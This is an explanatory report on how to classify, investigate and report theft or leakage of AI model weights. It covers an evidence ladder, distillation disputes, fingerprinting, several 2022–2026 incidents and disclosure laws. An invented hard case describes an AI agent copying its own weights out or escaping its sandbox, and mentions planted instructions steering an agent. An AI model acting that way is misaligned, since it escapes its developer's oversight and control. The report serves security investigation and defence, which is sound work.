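# Reporting and analysing theft or leakage of AI model weights

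## Model weights and what counts as their theft or leakage

Model weights are the numbers that an artificial intelligence model learns during training. A language model, the kind behind services such as ChatGPT and Claude, is mostly a long series of multiplications and additions. It turns text into numbers, passes them through a series of layers, and produces a probability for each possible next token (a word or part of a word). In its simplest form, a layer computes y = f(Wx + b), where x is the input, W is a grid of weights, b is a list of offsets called biases, and f is a fixed function. Training adjusts W and b repeatedly to improve the model's predictions. Security writers usually use "weights" to mean both W and b, as does *Securing AI Model Weights*, a report by the American research institute RAND (2024).

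When training ends, the developer saves the model's weights as files. Anyone with the full set can run the model without the developer's knowledge or consent, so competitors, criminals and governments have reason to steal them. Journalists, companies and officials use "stolen" for several different events, so anyone who investigates, reports or counts such losses first has to establish what the developer lost.

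### What is in the files, and what a holder still needs

The size of the files follows from one multiplication:

size in bytes = number of parameters × bytes per parameter

A model with one trillion parameters takes up 1 terabyte (TB) if each parameter is stored in one byte. At two bytes each, a common precision for training, it takes 2 TB. At half a byte each, it takes 500 gigabytes (GB), with some loss of quality. Some models use only a fraction of their parameters for any one token, but their files still have to hold all of them, so file size depends on the total count. A training checkpoint, the snapshot that a developer saves in mid-training, is usually larger because it also holds working values for the training procedure, often two per parameter.

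An investigator can use the size of the weights to estimate how long a theft over the network would take. Copying one terabyte, or 8 trillion bits, takes about two and a quarter hours at 1 gigabit per second. If a thief limits the transfer to 10 megabits per second to avoid setting off an alarm, it takes a little over nine days. RAND assumed in 2024 that the terabyte size of leading models makes unauthorised copying easier to monitor or prevent. That is reasonable, but it depends on someone watching the outbound traffic, and a thief can shrink the files first by rounding the weights to a lower precision.

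Running a model takes more than its weights. RAND names two further requirements: computing power for inference (running the finished model) and the architecture (the plan of how the layers fit together). RAND considers the architecture harder to secure than the weights, though a holder might infer it from the structure of the files. In practice the holder also needs the tokeniser (the table that converts text into numbers) and software to run the model. Hardware is the more serious obstacle for a small group, since it takes thirteen accelerator chips with 80 GB of memory each just to load 1 TB of weights.

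Someone who holds a copy of the weights can run the model without the training data and without spending what the developer spent on training. RAND cited reported training costs of $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, against an estimated half a cent or less to process a thousand tokens. These are 2024 prices, given only to show the gap. The developer's monitoring, account bans and filters apply only to its own service, so the developer won't see requests made to the copy. The holder can also retrain the copy to stop refusing requests.

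### Why copying differs from taking an object

Copying model weights leaves the developer's files and their dates unchanged, and the service runs as before, so an inventory will not reveal the theft. Keepers of nuclear material can weigh their stock and find a shortfall, but no comparable check exists for data.

Detecting a copy depends on records of who read the weight files, how much data left the network, and which account logged in from where. Systems keep these logs for a limited time, and some never record individual file reads. A developer may learn of a copy months later from a stranger's post, or may never learn of it. This is one source of under-reporting, the gap between the incidents that happened and those that someone detected and reported.

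Attempts to recover the weights fail for a similar reason. The police can seize a disk, and a court can order a defendant to delete a file, but neither proves that no other copy exists. By 2024, RAND had counted one irreversible leak of a leading model and a second that is debatable. The developer can still limit the damage by tracing the copy, warning others or closing the route through which the weights got out, but it cannot regain sole possession of them.

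### A ladder of events

Early reports of an incident often claim more than the evidence supports. For example, a headline may announce that a model was stolen when the developer has only found an open server. Six steps distinguish these claims, in rough order of how much control the developer has lost.

| Step | What happened | Evidence that places an incident here |
|---|---|---|
| Exposure | Someone unauthorised could have reached the weights, whether or not anyone did | A faulty permission, a leaked password or an unpatched server, with the dates on which the route was open |
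| Unauthorised access | Someone without permission reached the weights or the system holding them | A login, session or file listing for which no authorised person can account |
| Partial copy | Some of the weights left the systems where they were allowed to be | Reads of particular weight files plus a matching outbound transfer, or fragments found elsewhere whose values match |
| Complete copy | The whole set left | Reads of every file plus a sufficient transfer, or a full set found elsewhere |
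| Confirmed use | Someone ran the copy | A seized or observed server with the model running on it, or outputs that match the original number for number |
| Publication | Outsiders can download the weights | Public files that match the original |

Exfiltration is the general word for the copying steps. It means that a whole or partial copy of the weights has left the place where it was allowed to be. "Leak" describes how weights became available to people who were not meant to have them, either by accident or because an authorised holder passed them on. Leaked weights can therefore be published without any break-in. An incident can skip other steps too; for example, someone may post weights that nobody is known to have run.

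Proving that an intruder with access to model weights also copied them is the hardest step. A login to a server that holds weights proves only that the intruder had the opportunity to copy them. Investigators need a second trace, such as a bulk read or an unexplained transfer of about the right size. Size alone is weak evidence, since backups and ordinary research also move terabytes.

The best evidence for the upper steps is a match with the original. Matching cryptographic hashes, which are short fingerprints computed from files, show that two files are identical. But the hashes will differ if someone has changed even one weight, and rounding to a lower precision changes nearly all of them. Investigators then have to compare the weights themselves, or the exact probabilities that the two models assign to the same text. Similar prose or a similar manner of answering is not enough, because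 a model trained on another model's answers can also sound like it.

A thief who takes encrypted weight files without the key has a complete copy of the weights but can't use them. It makes sense to record this as a complete copy and note that the key wasn't taken, because a thief who later stole the key could decrypt the files and run the model.

Because evidence arrives late and in pieces, a record needs to state both the highest step that the evidence establishes and the highest step that it cannot rule out. "Unauthorised access established, complete copy not ruled out" is far more useful to a security team than "possible theft". It also keeps later readers from counting a suspected loss as a confirmed one, or treating missing logs as evidence that nothing was taken.

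### Losses that resemble weight theft

Unauthorised use of a hosted model is the most common incident that resembles weight theft. Most customers use a model without handling its weights, by sending requests to the developer's servers through an application programming interface (API). A secret key identifies each customer's account. A criminal who steals the key can run up bills on that account or resell the access, a practice that security firms call LLMjacking. The weights stay on the servers, and the owner can end the abuse by cancelling the key.

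Theft of source code or research ideas is distinct from theft of weights. In *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) use "algorithmic insights" to mean the novel techniques and design know-how that make AI systems better or cheaper. Weights can be kept on a few guarded servers, whereas insights are scattered over code, documents, chat messages and people's memories, and can leak in a conversation. Insights are valuable because they reduce the cost of training. For language models evaluated from 2012 to 2023, the computing power needed to reach a fixed level of performance halved about every eight months. A thief with insights but no weights must still pay for a training run. Stolen weights, however, can also reveal some of the techniques used to make them, as Brass-Gershovich and colleagues note. A break-in that reaches both code and weights calls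 for two entries, each with its own evidence.

Distillation is the hardest of these to distinguish from weight theft, because public debate in 2026 has conflated the two. To distil a model, a developer sends it many prompts, collects the answers and trains another model on them. The second model learns to imitate the first, but it has its own weights, often differing in number and arrangement, and its maker must pay to train it. Developers routinely distil their own large models into cheaper ones. The dispute is about distilling a competitor's model against its terms of use.

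Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), dated 23 February, accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of generating over 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. MiniMax accounted for more than 13 million of these and DeepSeek for just over 150,000. Anthropic based its attribution on internet addresses, request metadata and reports from industry partners, and summarised that evidence without releasing the logs. In a letter to two US senators dated 10 June, it also accused Alibaba of 28.8 million exchanges between 22 April and 5 June, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Anthropic, fighting lawsuits over alleged copying of song lyrics, accuses Alibaba*. Alibaba had no comment, according to Eastland's *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of 'illicitly' accessing Claude AI model*. On 8 September, the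 NSA, CISA and FBI published *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), an advisory that accuses those four companies, StepFun and Z.AI of extracting billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models since at least late 2024, likely with the Chinese government's awareness. The advisory's list of models that DeepSeek allegedly used to train R1 and V3 includes GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, months after R1, so either the list covers later versions of R1 and V3 or something in it is wrong. China's commerce ministry called the accusations groundless and said distillation is a neutral technique that US firms also use, according to Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026). Elon Musk's admission in court that xAI trained its models on OpenAI's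 output, reported in Engadget's *US authorities accuse Chinese AI companies of industrial-scale campaigns*, gives some support to the claim about US firms. Moonshot declined to comment for The Straits Times' *China says US accusations of AI theft are 'groundless'*, and DeepSeek, Alibaba and Z.AI did not immediately respond to requests for comment for AP's *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation*.

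Even if every one of these accusations is true, the conduct they describe does not reach the first step of the ladder, because the companies would have collected answers from Claude and GPT without taking their weights. The terms used for this conduct obscure that difference. Uren (2026), in *U.S. Vows to Fight Distillation Attacks*, gives "model extraction attacks" as another name for the practice, which sounds like the removal of a model. The US agencies use "unauthorized access" to mean access to a service in breach of its terms. They also classify the campaigns using categories from MITRE ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems, including exfiltration, according to Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026). RAND's scope in 2024 likewise included "mimicry" of weights alongside theft and copying.

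The confusion between distillation and weight theft has already entered incident records. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) runs a public monitor of AI incidents, and its entry for the September advisory is titled *US Accuses Chinese AI Firms of Systematic Theft of AI Models* (2026). An analyst who searched an incident database (a collection of incident records coded under fixed fields) for "theft" and "model" would count it as a stolen model. The traces an incident leaves are a better test than its title. Distillation appears in the public service's logs as round-the-clock traffic and repetitive prompts from coordinated accounts, while weight theft appears, if at all, in the logs of the storage and network behind that service. The one exception would be a person who used queries to recover actual parameter values, which would make a partial copy.

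### Four hard cases

The following cases are invented.

**A licensee reposts the weights.** A software firm pays for a copy of a model to run on its own servers, and one of its engineers uploads the files to a public site. This is a leak because the licence does not allow redistribution, even though the engineer was authorised to open the files. It counts as publication once someone matches the posted files with the original. It is also an insider case, since an insider is anyone with authorised access who misuses it or is used by others, including the staff of suppliers and licensees. The developer will find no trace of the leak in its own logs, because the files left the licensee's systems.

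A developer finds that one of its cloud storage buckets (containers for files), which held a full set of weights, was readable for nineteen days by anyone with the address. The team logged individual reads only during the last seven days, and those logs show no outside visitor. The evidence establishes exposure, but a complete copy remains possible for the first twelve days, and the record should state that. "We have no evidence of access" would be true of those twelve days but nearly uninformative, because the developer had no means of collecting such evidence. If the logs had covered all nineteen days and shown no outside visitor, the developer could have closed the case as exposure only.

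**An intruder copies half the files.** A model has 400 billion parameters at two bytes each, stored as 100 files of 8 GB. Read logs show that an intruder opened 50 of them, and network logs show 400 GB going out. This is a partial copy. Every token has to pass through all the model's layers, so half the files will not run as the original did, though they may reveal the architecture and some of the techniques. The intruder may also come back for the rest, or already have it from an earlier undetected intrusion.

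Without the read logs, the 400 GB transfer could be either half of this model at its original precision or a complete copy at half that precision, rounded to one byte per parameter. The record would then have to list a complete copy as a possibility.

**A model copies its own weights out.** Developers increasingly let models act as agents, which run commands and move files on their own. Self-exfiltration is when such a model copies its own weights, without permission, to a place outside its developer's control. On the ladder, this counts as a partial or complete copy, like any other. If the copy then runs somewhere, that counts as confirmed use, even if no person is operating it.

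When an AI agent sends out model weights, it can be hard to decide who the actor is. If an outsider planted the instructions that led the agent to send the files, the outsider is the actor and the model was the tool. If an employee gave the order, it is an insider case. The model itself belongs in the actor field only if the logs of prompts and commands show that nobody asked for the copy. The term "insider" refers to people, so an incident form that offers only "outsider" and "insider" has no suitable option for this case. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) classes loss of control as a malfunction, separate from malicious use.

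Investigators should also check whether the weights themselves were copied. An agent often consists of a small program that sends requests to a model hosted elsewhere. If the agent copies that program to an outside machine and keeps running there, it has escaped its sandbox, but the weights are still on the developer's servers. The developer has a serious incident to report, but can still stop the agent by cutting off its access to the model.

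## Known cases and how each loss was established

People outside the company that owned the model revealed most known losses of weights, either by posting the files or by noticing that an unfamiliar model answered like one they already knew. Once the files are public, investigators can fairly easily establish what the company lost. When no copy appears, as in the Fireworks AI intrusions of October 2026, they have only logs, and their findings depend on what the company chose to record months earlier.

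### From a suspicion to a finding

An investigation starts with a list of the files that held weights at the time of the incident. Besides the finished model, the list should include training checkpoints, backups, lower-precision versions, and copies at cloud providers, contractors and customers. Each entry gives the file's size, location and cryptographic hash, and names everyone who could read it, including automated accounts and suppliers with access keys. Investigators can sometimes establish early that the intruder could not reach the weights, because the account they took over had no right to read the weight store and they got no further.

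Investigators then determine the period they have to account for, from the earliest moment the intruder could have got in to the moment the company closed the route. This period usually begins well before the alarm. *“Black October” for AI Developer Platforms* (Read and McCarthy, 2026), a post for the security firm Wiz, dates an intrusion at Nvidia's developer platform Brev from 4 to 20 October 2026. Read-access logs that went back only a week from 20 October would miss the first ten days. Logs also keep expiring during the response, and rebuilding a server wipes it, so investigators need to copy the logs and the affected disks before anyone starts repairs.

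Outbound traffic comes next. Comparing it with file size rarely proves that a copy left, but it can rule one out. Suppose a model has 70 billion parameters, so that its files take up 140 GB at two bytes each, and an intruder had access for thirty days. Read logs cover the last twenty days and contain nothing odd. Network logs cover all thirty, and they record 12 GB going to addresses that nobody recognises during the first ten days. Even at two bits per parameter, which damages a model badly, the weights would need more room than that:

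70 billion × 2 bits ÷ 8 bits per byte = 17.5 GB

So a complete copy did not leave over the network in those ten days, although a partial copy of up to 12 GB may have. This conclusion holds only if the network logs count all traffic on every route out, including backup links and transfers between cloud accounts. Many networks record only a sample of packets. The calculation also does not cover a copy carried out on a disk.

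The method doesn't help much with small files. Companies often customise an open model by training an adapter, a small set of extra weights loaded alongside the original. An adapter for a 70-billion-parameter model may take up only a few hundred megabytes, which is hard to notice in a day's ordinary traffic. Investigators then depend on read logs, and without them may never find out whether the adapter was taken.

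Meanwhile, investigators should search for copies on model-sharing sites, torrent indexes and the forums where earlier leaks appeared. File hashes and file names are the quickest to search for, followed by the dimensions of the weight matrices, which stay the same if someone slightly alters the values. Finding a copy answers most of the investigators' questions, but failing to find one is only weak evidence that the weights weren't stolen, because a government or competitor that had taken them would have strong reasons to keep them private.

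### Comparing a suspect model with the original

Fingerprinting means identifying a model by features that survive copying and moderate alteration. The available methods depend on whether the investigator has the suspect model's files or can only send it questions.

Investigators who have the files can test whether two models share an origin, using a method that Zhu and colleagues describe in *Independence Tests for Language Models* (2025). The method compares the order of the units inside a layer. This order is arbitrary, because swapping two units along with their connections doesn't change the model's outputs. Two models that started training from separate random values will therefore have their units in unrelated orders, while a copy keeps the original order even after further training.

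The test measures how similar the two models' weights are, then shuffles the units of one model many times and measures again after each shuffle. If the models are unrelated, the real order should look no more similar than the shuffled ones. With m shuffles, of which k score at least as high as the real order:

p = (1 + k) ÷ (1 + m)

If none of 999 shuffles scores as high, p is 0.001, meaning that an unrelated pair would produce a result this strong about once in a thousand tests. Zhu and colleagues tested all 210 pairs of 21 open models and correctly identified every related pair. A thief could shuffle the units to hide the copying, and the investigator would then have to match them up again before comparing the models.

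Shared origin does not prove theft, though, because many companies build on the same public models, and tests will show that their products are related. In two of the cases below, NovelAI's and Mistral's, the weights started from someone else's released model. For models like these, investigators should subtract the public weights and compare only what each company's own training changed.

If the suspect model runs on somebody else's server, the investigator can only send prompts. *TRAP* (Gubri et al., 2024) describes how to find a string of characters that makes one particular model answer a request for a random number with a number the tester chose in advance. Other models rarely give that number when sent the same string. The paper reports that a single question identified the target model more than 95% of the time, with a false match rate under 0.2%. The operator of a suspect service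 can lower the identification rate by adding its own instructions or retraining the model.

Those rates are good enough for testing one suspect but poor for a general search. Suppose a company checks 5,000 services, one of which really runs the stolen model. At a false-match rate of 0.2%, it should expect about ten false matches and at most one true match, so any given match is probably wrong. Now suppose other evidence already suggests a 50% chance that a particular service is running the model. A match there raises the probability to over 99%. A report of a fingerprint match should therefore also state how many models were tested and why the matching one was selected.

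### What "no indication of exfiltration" is worth

Companies often announce that they have found no indication of exfiltration, and readers tend to take this to mean that no copy of the weights got out. How well the announcement supports that conclusion depends on how likely it is that copying would have left a trace and that investigators would have found it.

Call that chance d, and let p be the probability of copying as the investigators judged it before they opened the logs. If they then find nothing, the probability that the intruder copied the weights is:

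p(1 − d) ÷ (p(1 − d) + 1 − p)

Suppose the probability of theft before an investigation, p, is 30%. If a company has patchy logs and its chance of detecting a theft that happened, d, is 20%, finding nothing lowers the probability only to about 26%. If a company records every read and every outbound transfer, d might be 95%, and finding nothing lowers the probability to about 2%. Both companies could publish the same statement that they found no evidence of theft. These figures are invented, and nobody can measure d exactly, but a company can publish the facts that d depends on: which logs it had, which dates they covered and which routes out they missed.

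Infobae's *Una ola de ciberataques afecta a plataformas de inteligencia artificial* (2026) covers an incident that Northflank, a hosting platform, reported on 30 October. Northflank told its customers to assume that intruders had all their environment variables (settings in which software keeps passwords and access keys) and to replace every credential. This is sensible advice for keys, since replacing them takes an afternoon and makes the stolen ones useless. The owner of exposed weights cannot make stolen copies useless in this way, and so has more need to know whether anyone copied them.

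### Fireworks AI, October 2026

Fireworks AI, based in San Mateo, California, runs AI models for more than 10,000 customers and provides tools for training models. Two intrusions in October 2026 exposed customers' data. In its statements about the intrusions over the following month, the company considerably changed what it said about model weights.

On 6 October Fireworks discovered that someone was using its internal credentials without permission. It began notifying customers the next day (林, 2026, *警惕AI資安風險*) and published its first bulletin on 9 October (杨, 2026, *Fireworks AI更新安全事件通报*). Fireworks reported in the bulletin that the intruder had accessed environment variables used in evaluation jobs in a limited number of customer accounts. It had found no evidence of access to customers' models, datasets, training data, personal information or inference traffic (TechRadar, *Uber data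 breach sees hackers steal license information on thousands of drivers*).

The other intrusion began on 23 October at a cloud provider that hosted Fireworks' research and development machines. The next day the intruder reached those machines through the provider and ran an unauthorised job on them, which exposed more customer data (Greig, *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches*, 2026). A person familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that tens of thousands of files were involved, some of them containing customer data (Bloomberg, in Claims Journal, *Nvidia-Backed Fireworks AI Notifies Customers of Its Second Hack in Weeks*, 2026).

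Fireworks detected this intrusion on the day it happened, according to 杨. That limits the time available for copying only slightly, because the 140 GB model in the earlier example would take about nineteen minutes to send at 1 gigabit per second.

On 9 November, a month after reporting no evidence of access to customer models, Fireworks revised its bulletin. The company said that when it published the first version, it knew only of access to stored secrets such as keys. It had since discovered effects on account and billing information and, for a limited set of accounts, "impact to secrets, datasets, and incomplete models", as quoted by TechRadar.

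The first bulletin may have been accurate about what Fireworks knew on 9 October, but it misled anyone who relied on it later. Infobae repeated the "no evidence" finding on 7 November, two days before the revision. Citing Reuters, da Costa reports in *Hackers Stole Uber Drivers' License Data Through an AI Vendor* that Fireworks alerted Uber on 9 October and that Uber determined on 13 October, more than three weeks before Infobae's report, that someone had accessed personal information.

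The case of Notion, which makes workplace software, changed in the same way, according to UA.News' *Notion Confirms Leak of User Correspondence Due to Fireworks AI Hack*. When Fireworks told its partners of the unauthorised access on 2 November, only synthetic test data was believed to be affected. On 6 November Fireworks warned that real customer records might be involved, and on 8 November Notion had a confirmed list of what the intruders had obtained, which included transcripts of its users' conversations with its AI. Notion had disconnected from Fireworks on 3 November and deleted all the files it kept there. This was a reasonable way to prevent further loss, but an investigator would want an exact copy of the files first, because the list of what an intruder could have read depends on them.

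#### Which intrusion reached the weights

Press accounts disagree about which incident exposed the models. Claims Journal links the incomplete models to the early October intrusion, while the Russian business outlet Инк lists model weights among the data exposed through the cloud provider on 24 October. 杨 gives a single list of exposed data for both incidents.

The revised bulletin suggests that the incomplete models were exposed in the early October intrusion. Its passage about them moves from what Fireworks knew when it published the first bulletin to what it had discovered since, which reads as a correction to the account of 6 October, although "since" could cover both intrusions. Uber's dates provide some independent support. Eleven days before anyone used the cloud provider to reach Fireworks' machines, Uber had already confirmed that someone had accessed its drivers' data, so the stolen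 credentials must have opened stored customer data as well as keys. However, development machines are a natural place to find unfinished models, which supports the later intrusion.

On balance, the early October intrusion is the better-supported answer. A careful record would mark it as probable and leave 24 October open.

#### Whose models they were

None of these reports names the owners. A Fireworks spokesperson mentioned Notion and Cursor, a maker of coding software, among the customers it was working with, and Uber has notified its drivers. But the losses reported for those three companies are chat transcripts at Notion, records of coding sessions at Cursor, and driving-licence details at Uber, rather than model weights. Notion told its customers that it used Fireworks partly to run open-weight models, which anyone can download.

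Fireworks mainly sells developers access to open models, so the affected models may well be customised versions of public ones. In that case, an intruder would gain only what the customer's training had added, perhaps as a small adapter. That loss would be less serious than the theft of a leading developer's weights, and harder to trace through network traffic.

#### Whether anyone copied them

"Impact" could mean that someone read, copied, altered or deleted the files, and reporters interpreted it differently. 林 describes unauthorised access to weights. Greig's headline refers to hackers stealing data, and his article mentions datasets and other AI-related data without specifying weights. In 杨, a subheading describes a leak of unfinished weights, while the text below it lists them as data that someone accessed illegally. UA.News' *Cyberattack on Fireworks AI exposed Notion customers’ chats*,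 which summarises TechCrunch's coverage, mentions payment information and datasets but no models. A reader who saw only one of these reports could conclude that thieves had taken model weights, or that the incident did not involve weights.

"Incomplete" is also ambiguous. It could mean that the model was still in training or that the intruder reached only some of its files. 杨 uses a Chinese word for "unfinished", and 林 uses one for "not whole". The two meanings correspond to different entries on the ladder of events. Someone who copies every file of a half-trained model has a complete copy of a checkpoint, which will run, though probably not well. Half the files of a finished model are only a partial copy.

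The findings about Cursor's part of the same incident are firmer because they specify how the attacker got in and what the attacker did. Network Security Magazine's *Cursor Says Stolen Fireworks AI Key Led to Trojanized Claude Code Extension* reports that Fireworks exposed an access key Cursor had issued to it, and that the attacker used the key to copy data from a storage bucket Cursor shared with Fireworks. It describes the data as records of coding sessions, mostly from 2025, some of which still contained credentials. Those credentials gave the attacker access to other Cursor systems, and on 29 October the attacker used a stolen internal credential to place a malicious program in Cursor's extension marketplace. The report doesn't mention weights, but it shows that an intruder copied stored data in bulk and then used it. This makes it harder to assume that intruders at Fireworks looked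 at model files without taking them.

The apparent motive is weak evidence that the attackers did not take model weights. Fireworks attributes the early October intrusion to a financially motivated criminal group and connects the attacks with the resale of access to hosted models. Criminals seeking access keys may have no use for a stranger's half-trained model, but they may have copied everything within reach and sorted it later.

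The entry for Fireworks could read: "The company's own statement establishes that there was unauthorised access to customers' incomplete models. Partial or complete copying has not been ruled out. The access probably occurred in the early October intrusion. The models' owners have not been made public." The entry can be revised if Fireworks publishes read logs or transfer volumes. 杨 reported on 11 November that the investigation was still open and that Fireworks had not ruled out finding further effects.

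One of its negative findings is stronger than the rest. According to 杨, Fireworks had no evidence that customer prompts or outputs had leaked, and its service for running models doesn't store them by default. An intruder can't copy past prompts from a system that never stored them, so this finding depends much less on good logs. Weights lack this protection because they must be stored before anyone can run the model.

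### Earlier cases, and one that involved no weights

In three older cases the weights became public, so there is little doubt that they were copied. This section includes the Mythos case because people have described it in similar terms.

| Case | What got out | Who took or released it | How it came to light | Step on the ladder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NovelAI, October 2022 | Source code and the weights of image generators | An unidentified intruder | The files appeared as a public torrent, and the company confirmed a break-in | Publication, with confirmed use |
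| Meta's LLaMA, March 2023 | The weights of a family of language models | An unidentified person, probably someone with approved access | A torrent link appeared on the forum 4chan | Publication, with confirmed use |
| Mistral's "miqu", January 2024 | A lower-precision version of an older model | An employee of a customer | Users noticed the resemblance, and Mistral's chief executive confirmed it | Publication, with confirmed use |
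| Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 | Use of a hosted model | A small group, through a supplier | Bloomberg reported it | None, since no weights are known to have been within reach |
| Fireworks AI, October 2026 | "Incomplete models" belonging to unnamed customers | A financially motivated criminal group, if the early October intrusion was the one | The company's own investigation | Unauthorised access, with copying not ruled out |

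NovelAI sells a service that writes stories and draws anime-style pictures. On 6 October 2022 someone broke into its code repositories, and a torrent containing its software and image models soon circulated. The company confirmed the break-in in a notice to users and described the loss as proprietary software and source code. Evidence that the weights were genuine came largely from people who downloaded them. They entered the same description, settings and random seed into the leaked model and the paid service, and got nearly the same picture. This is a good test for an image generator because the seed fixes the random noise from which the picture starts, and an unrelated model would turn that noise into a different picture.

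Meta announced LLaMA on 24 February 2023 and gave the weights to researchers who applied for them, under a licence that barred commercial use. About a week later, a torrent link appeared on 4chan. The four models had roughly 7, 13, 33 and 65 billion parameters, which at two bytes each comes to about 236 GB, close to the size of the torrent. A researcher who already held Meta's official copy provided better evidence by telling The Verge that the leaked files matched it. Meta said that some people had tried to get around its approval process, and it sent takedown requests, but the files had already been widely copied. Nobody has publicly shown who posted them. An approved applicant is the most likely source, since Meta had given the files to many of them and reported no break-in.

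At the end of January 2024, an anonymous user posted a model called "miqu-1-70b" on Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. People who tried it thought its answers closely resembled those of Mistral Medium, which the French company Mistral then offered only through its own service. The resemblance could not rule out distillation, and hashes could not confirm a match because the files held only lower-precision versions of the weights.

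Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, confirmed the leak within days. He wrote that an "over-enthusiastic employee" of an early customer had leaked an old model, which Mistral had retrained from Meta's Llama 2, and that the leaked copy carried a watermark. A developer that puts a different watermark in each customer's copy can trace a leaked copy to a customer, provided the watermark survives rounding of the weights. Mensch did not explain how Mistral's watermark worked or whether the company had used it to identify the customer.

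In 2024, RAND counted one irreversible leak of a leading model and a debatable second, presumably LLaMA and miqu. In both cases the company had chosen to give weights to outsiders, so neither leak is much evidence of how well Meta or Mistral guarded the servers that held the originals.

In April 2026 Bloomberg reported that a small group had been using Claude Mythos Preview without permission through the environment of one of Anthropic's suppliers. Anthropic, which had offered the model only to selected organisations, said it was investigating. The group could send the model prompts and read its answers. Such access can be dangerous when a developer has restricted a model because of what it can do, but it does not give anyone the weights. If the supplier had held the weights on its own machines, the same weakness would have been far more serious.

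### Leads from 2025 and 2026

Several other recent incidents do not qualify for the table because the intruder does not appear to have had access to the weights. In the spring of 2025 an xAI employee left an access key in a public code repository. KrebsOnSecurity's *xAI Dev Leaks API Key for Private SpaceX, Tesla LLMs* (2025) reports that the key allowed queries to at least 60 private models, some of which appeared to have been trained on data from SpaceX and Tesla. GitGuardian, a company that scans for leaked credentials, alerted the employee on 2 March, but the key still worked on 30 April, so outsiders could have used unreleased models for about two months. Nothing in the article suggests that the key gave access to the weight files, so the case does not reach the first step on the ladder.

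In tests presented in 2024, Wiz researchers uploaded malicious models to Hugging Face, Replicate and SAP AI Core, broke out of the containers that separated customers from one another, and reached other customers' private models. In TechTarget's *Wiz researchers hacked into leading AI infrastructure providers* (2024), one of them described access to "millions of confidential AI artifacts", a term that covered datasets and code as well as models. The researchers reported the faults to the companies, which fixed them. The tests established that private models were exposed at three services that held a great many models, but not whether anyone else had already used the same route. Each platform would have to check its logs for that, and could find only the activity they had recorded.

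Autumn 2026 has produced the most leads. Read and McCarthy counted at least nine AI developer platforms that disclosed incidents in October, including Fireworks, Lightning AI, Railway and Northflank. By early November Wiz's count had reached 14, according to Infobae, which also reports that Wiz had found no common vulnerability and too little evidence to attribute every intrusion to one group. Public reports typically describe stolen access keys, and several investigations were still open. Of the incidents described here, only the one at Fireworks has a company statement that mentions customers' models. Fireworks took a month to make that statement, so it is too early to conclude that the other platforms lost no weights.

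### Was there no confirmed theft before 2026?

The second *International AI Safety Report* stated that, as of December 2025, no theft of model weights had been both confirmed and publicly documented. Some weights had already been stolen or leaked by 2022, but people quote such statements as if none ever had been. Whether the report's statement is true depends on what counts as theft and whose models are included.

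| Meaning of "weight theft" | Cases that qualify by December 2025 | Is the statement true? |
|---|---|---|
| Weights reached people who were not meant to have them, by any route | NovelAI, LLaMA, miqu | No |
| An intruder copied the weights of any AI model | NovelAI | No |
| An intruder copied the weights of a general-purpose model from a leading developer | None publicly known | Yes |

The narrowest meaning is probably the intended one, since the Safety Report deals with general-purpose AI. That meaning excludes NovelAI's image generators, which aren't general-purpose, and LLaMA and miqu, which were leaked by people who, as far as anyone knows, already had the files. The word "confirmed" could also exclude NovelAI if it requires the owner to acknowledge the loss of weights specifically, because the company's notice referred to software and source code. But that would be a strange reason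 to leave the case out, since anyone could download the model and compare its pictures with those from the paid service.

Even in its narrow meaning, the statement describes only what people have detected, admitted and published. It would still be true if an intruder had taken a leading developer's weights in 2024 and run them privately. Working out how often weight theft happens requires an estimate of how many thefts go unnoticed, which a list of confirmed cases can't provide.

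The Fireworks intrusion happened too late to affect a statement about December 2025. If the statement were extended to November 2026, the narrow version would still hold on the published evidence, because nobody has shown that the intruders copied the models or that a leading developer owned them. Evidence of copying alone would add a second case to the middle row of the table. Overturning the narrow version would also require evidence that at least one of the models was a leading developer's general-purpose model.

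## Who must be told, and when

If an employee of a private American AI developer copies a complete model, the developer may have no duty under US law to tell any authority, as long as it knows of no injury. A developer that has signed the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI has agreed to report such a loss within five days. EU cybersecurity law may require a first warning within 24 hours, depending on how regulators classify the developer's business. Most of these reports are confidential, so even full compliance would add little to the public list of confirmed thefts.

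The table gives the main duties as they stood in mid-November 2026.

| Law | Who reports | To whom | Deadline | Does the report become public? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and its Code of Practice | Providers of the most capable general-purpose models | The European Commission's AI Office and, where applicable, national authorities | "Without undue delay" under the Act; five days for a serious cybersecurity breach under the Code | No |
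| NIS2, the EU cybersecurity directive | Mostly medium and large organisations in listed sectors, including cloud providers | The national authority or incident response team | Early warning in 24 hours, notification in 72 hours, final report a month later | Not normally |
| GDPR, the EU data protection law | Organisations that decide how personal data are used | The data protection authority, and the people affected if the risk to them is high | 72 hours where feasible; people at high risk, without undue delay | Not normally |
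| California's SB 53 | Developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations | The state's Office of Emergency Services | 15 days, or 24 hours to a suitable authority if death or serious injury is imminent | No, but anonymised yearly summaries start in 2027 |
| New York's RAISE Act, from 1 January 2027 | Developers of models above the same threshold | An office in the Department of Financial Services | 72 hours, or 24 hours to a suitable authority if death or serious injury is imminent | No, but anonymised yearly summaries start in 2028 |
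| Form 8-K, Item 1.05 | Companies with publicly traded shares in the US | The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) | Four business days after deciding that the incident is material | Yes |
| CIRCIA rule, not yet in force | As proposed, larger companies in 16 critical sectors | CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency | 72 hours, or 24 hours after paying a ransom | No |

### When copying alone is enough

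Article 55 of the AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" to report serious incidents to the AI Office. Any model trained with more than 10^25 operations is presumed to be in this class. The Code of Practice is a voluntary tool for complying with the Act, according to the Georgetown University research centre CSET. Providers may show compliance in other ways, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). The Commission's enforcement powers began on 2 August 2026.

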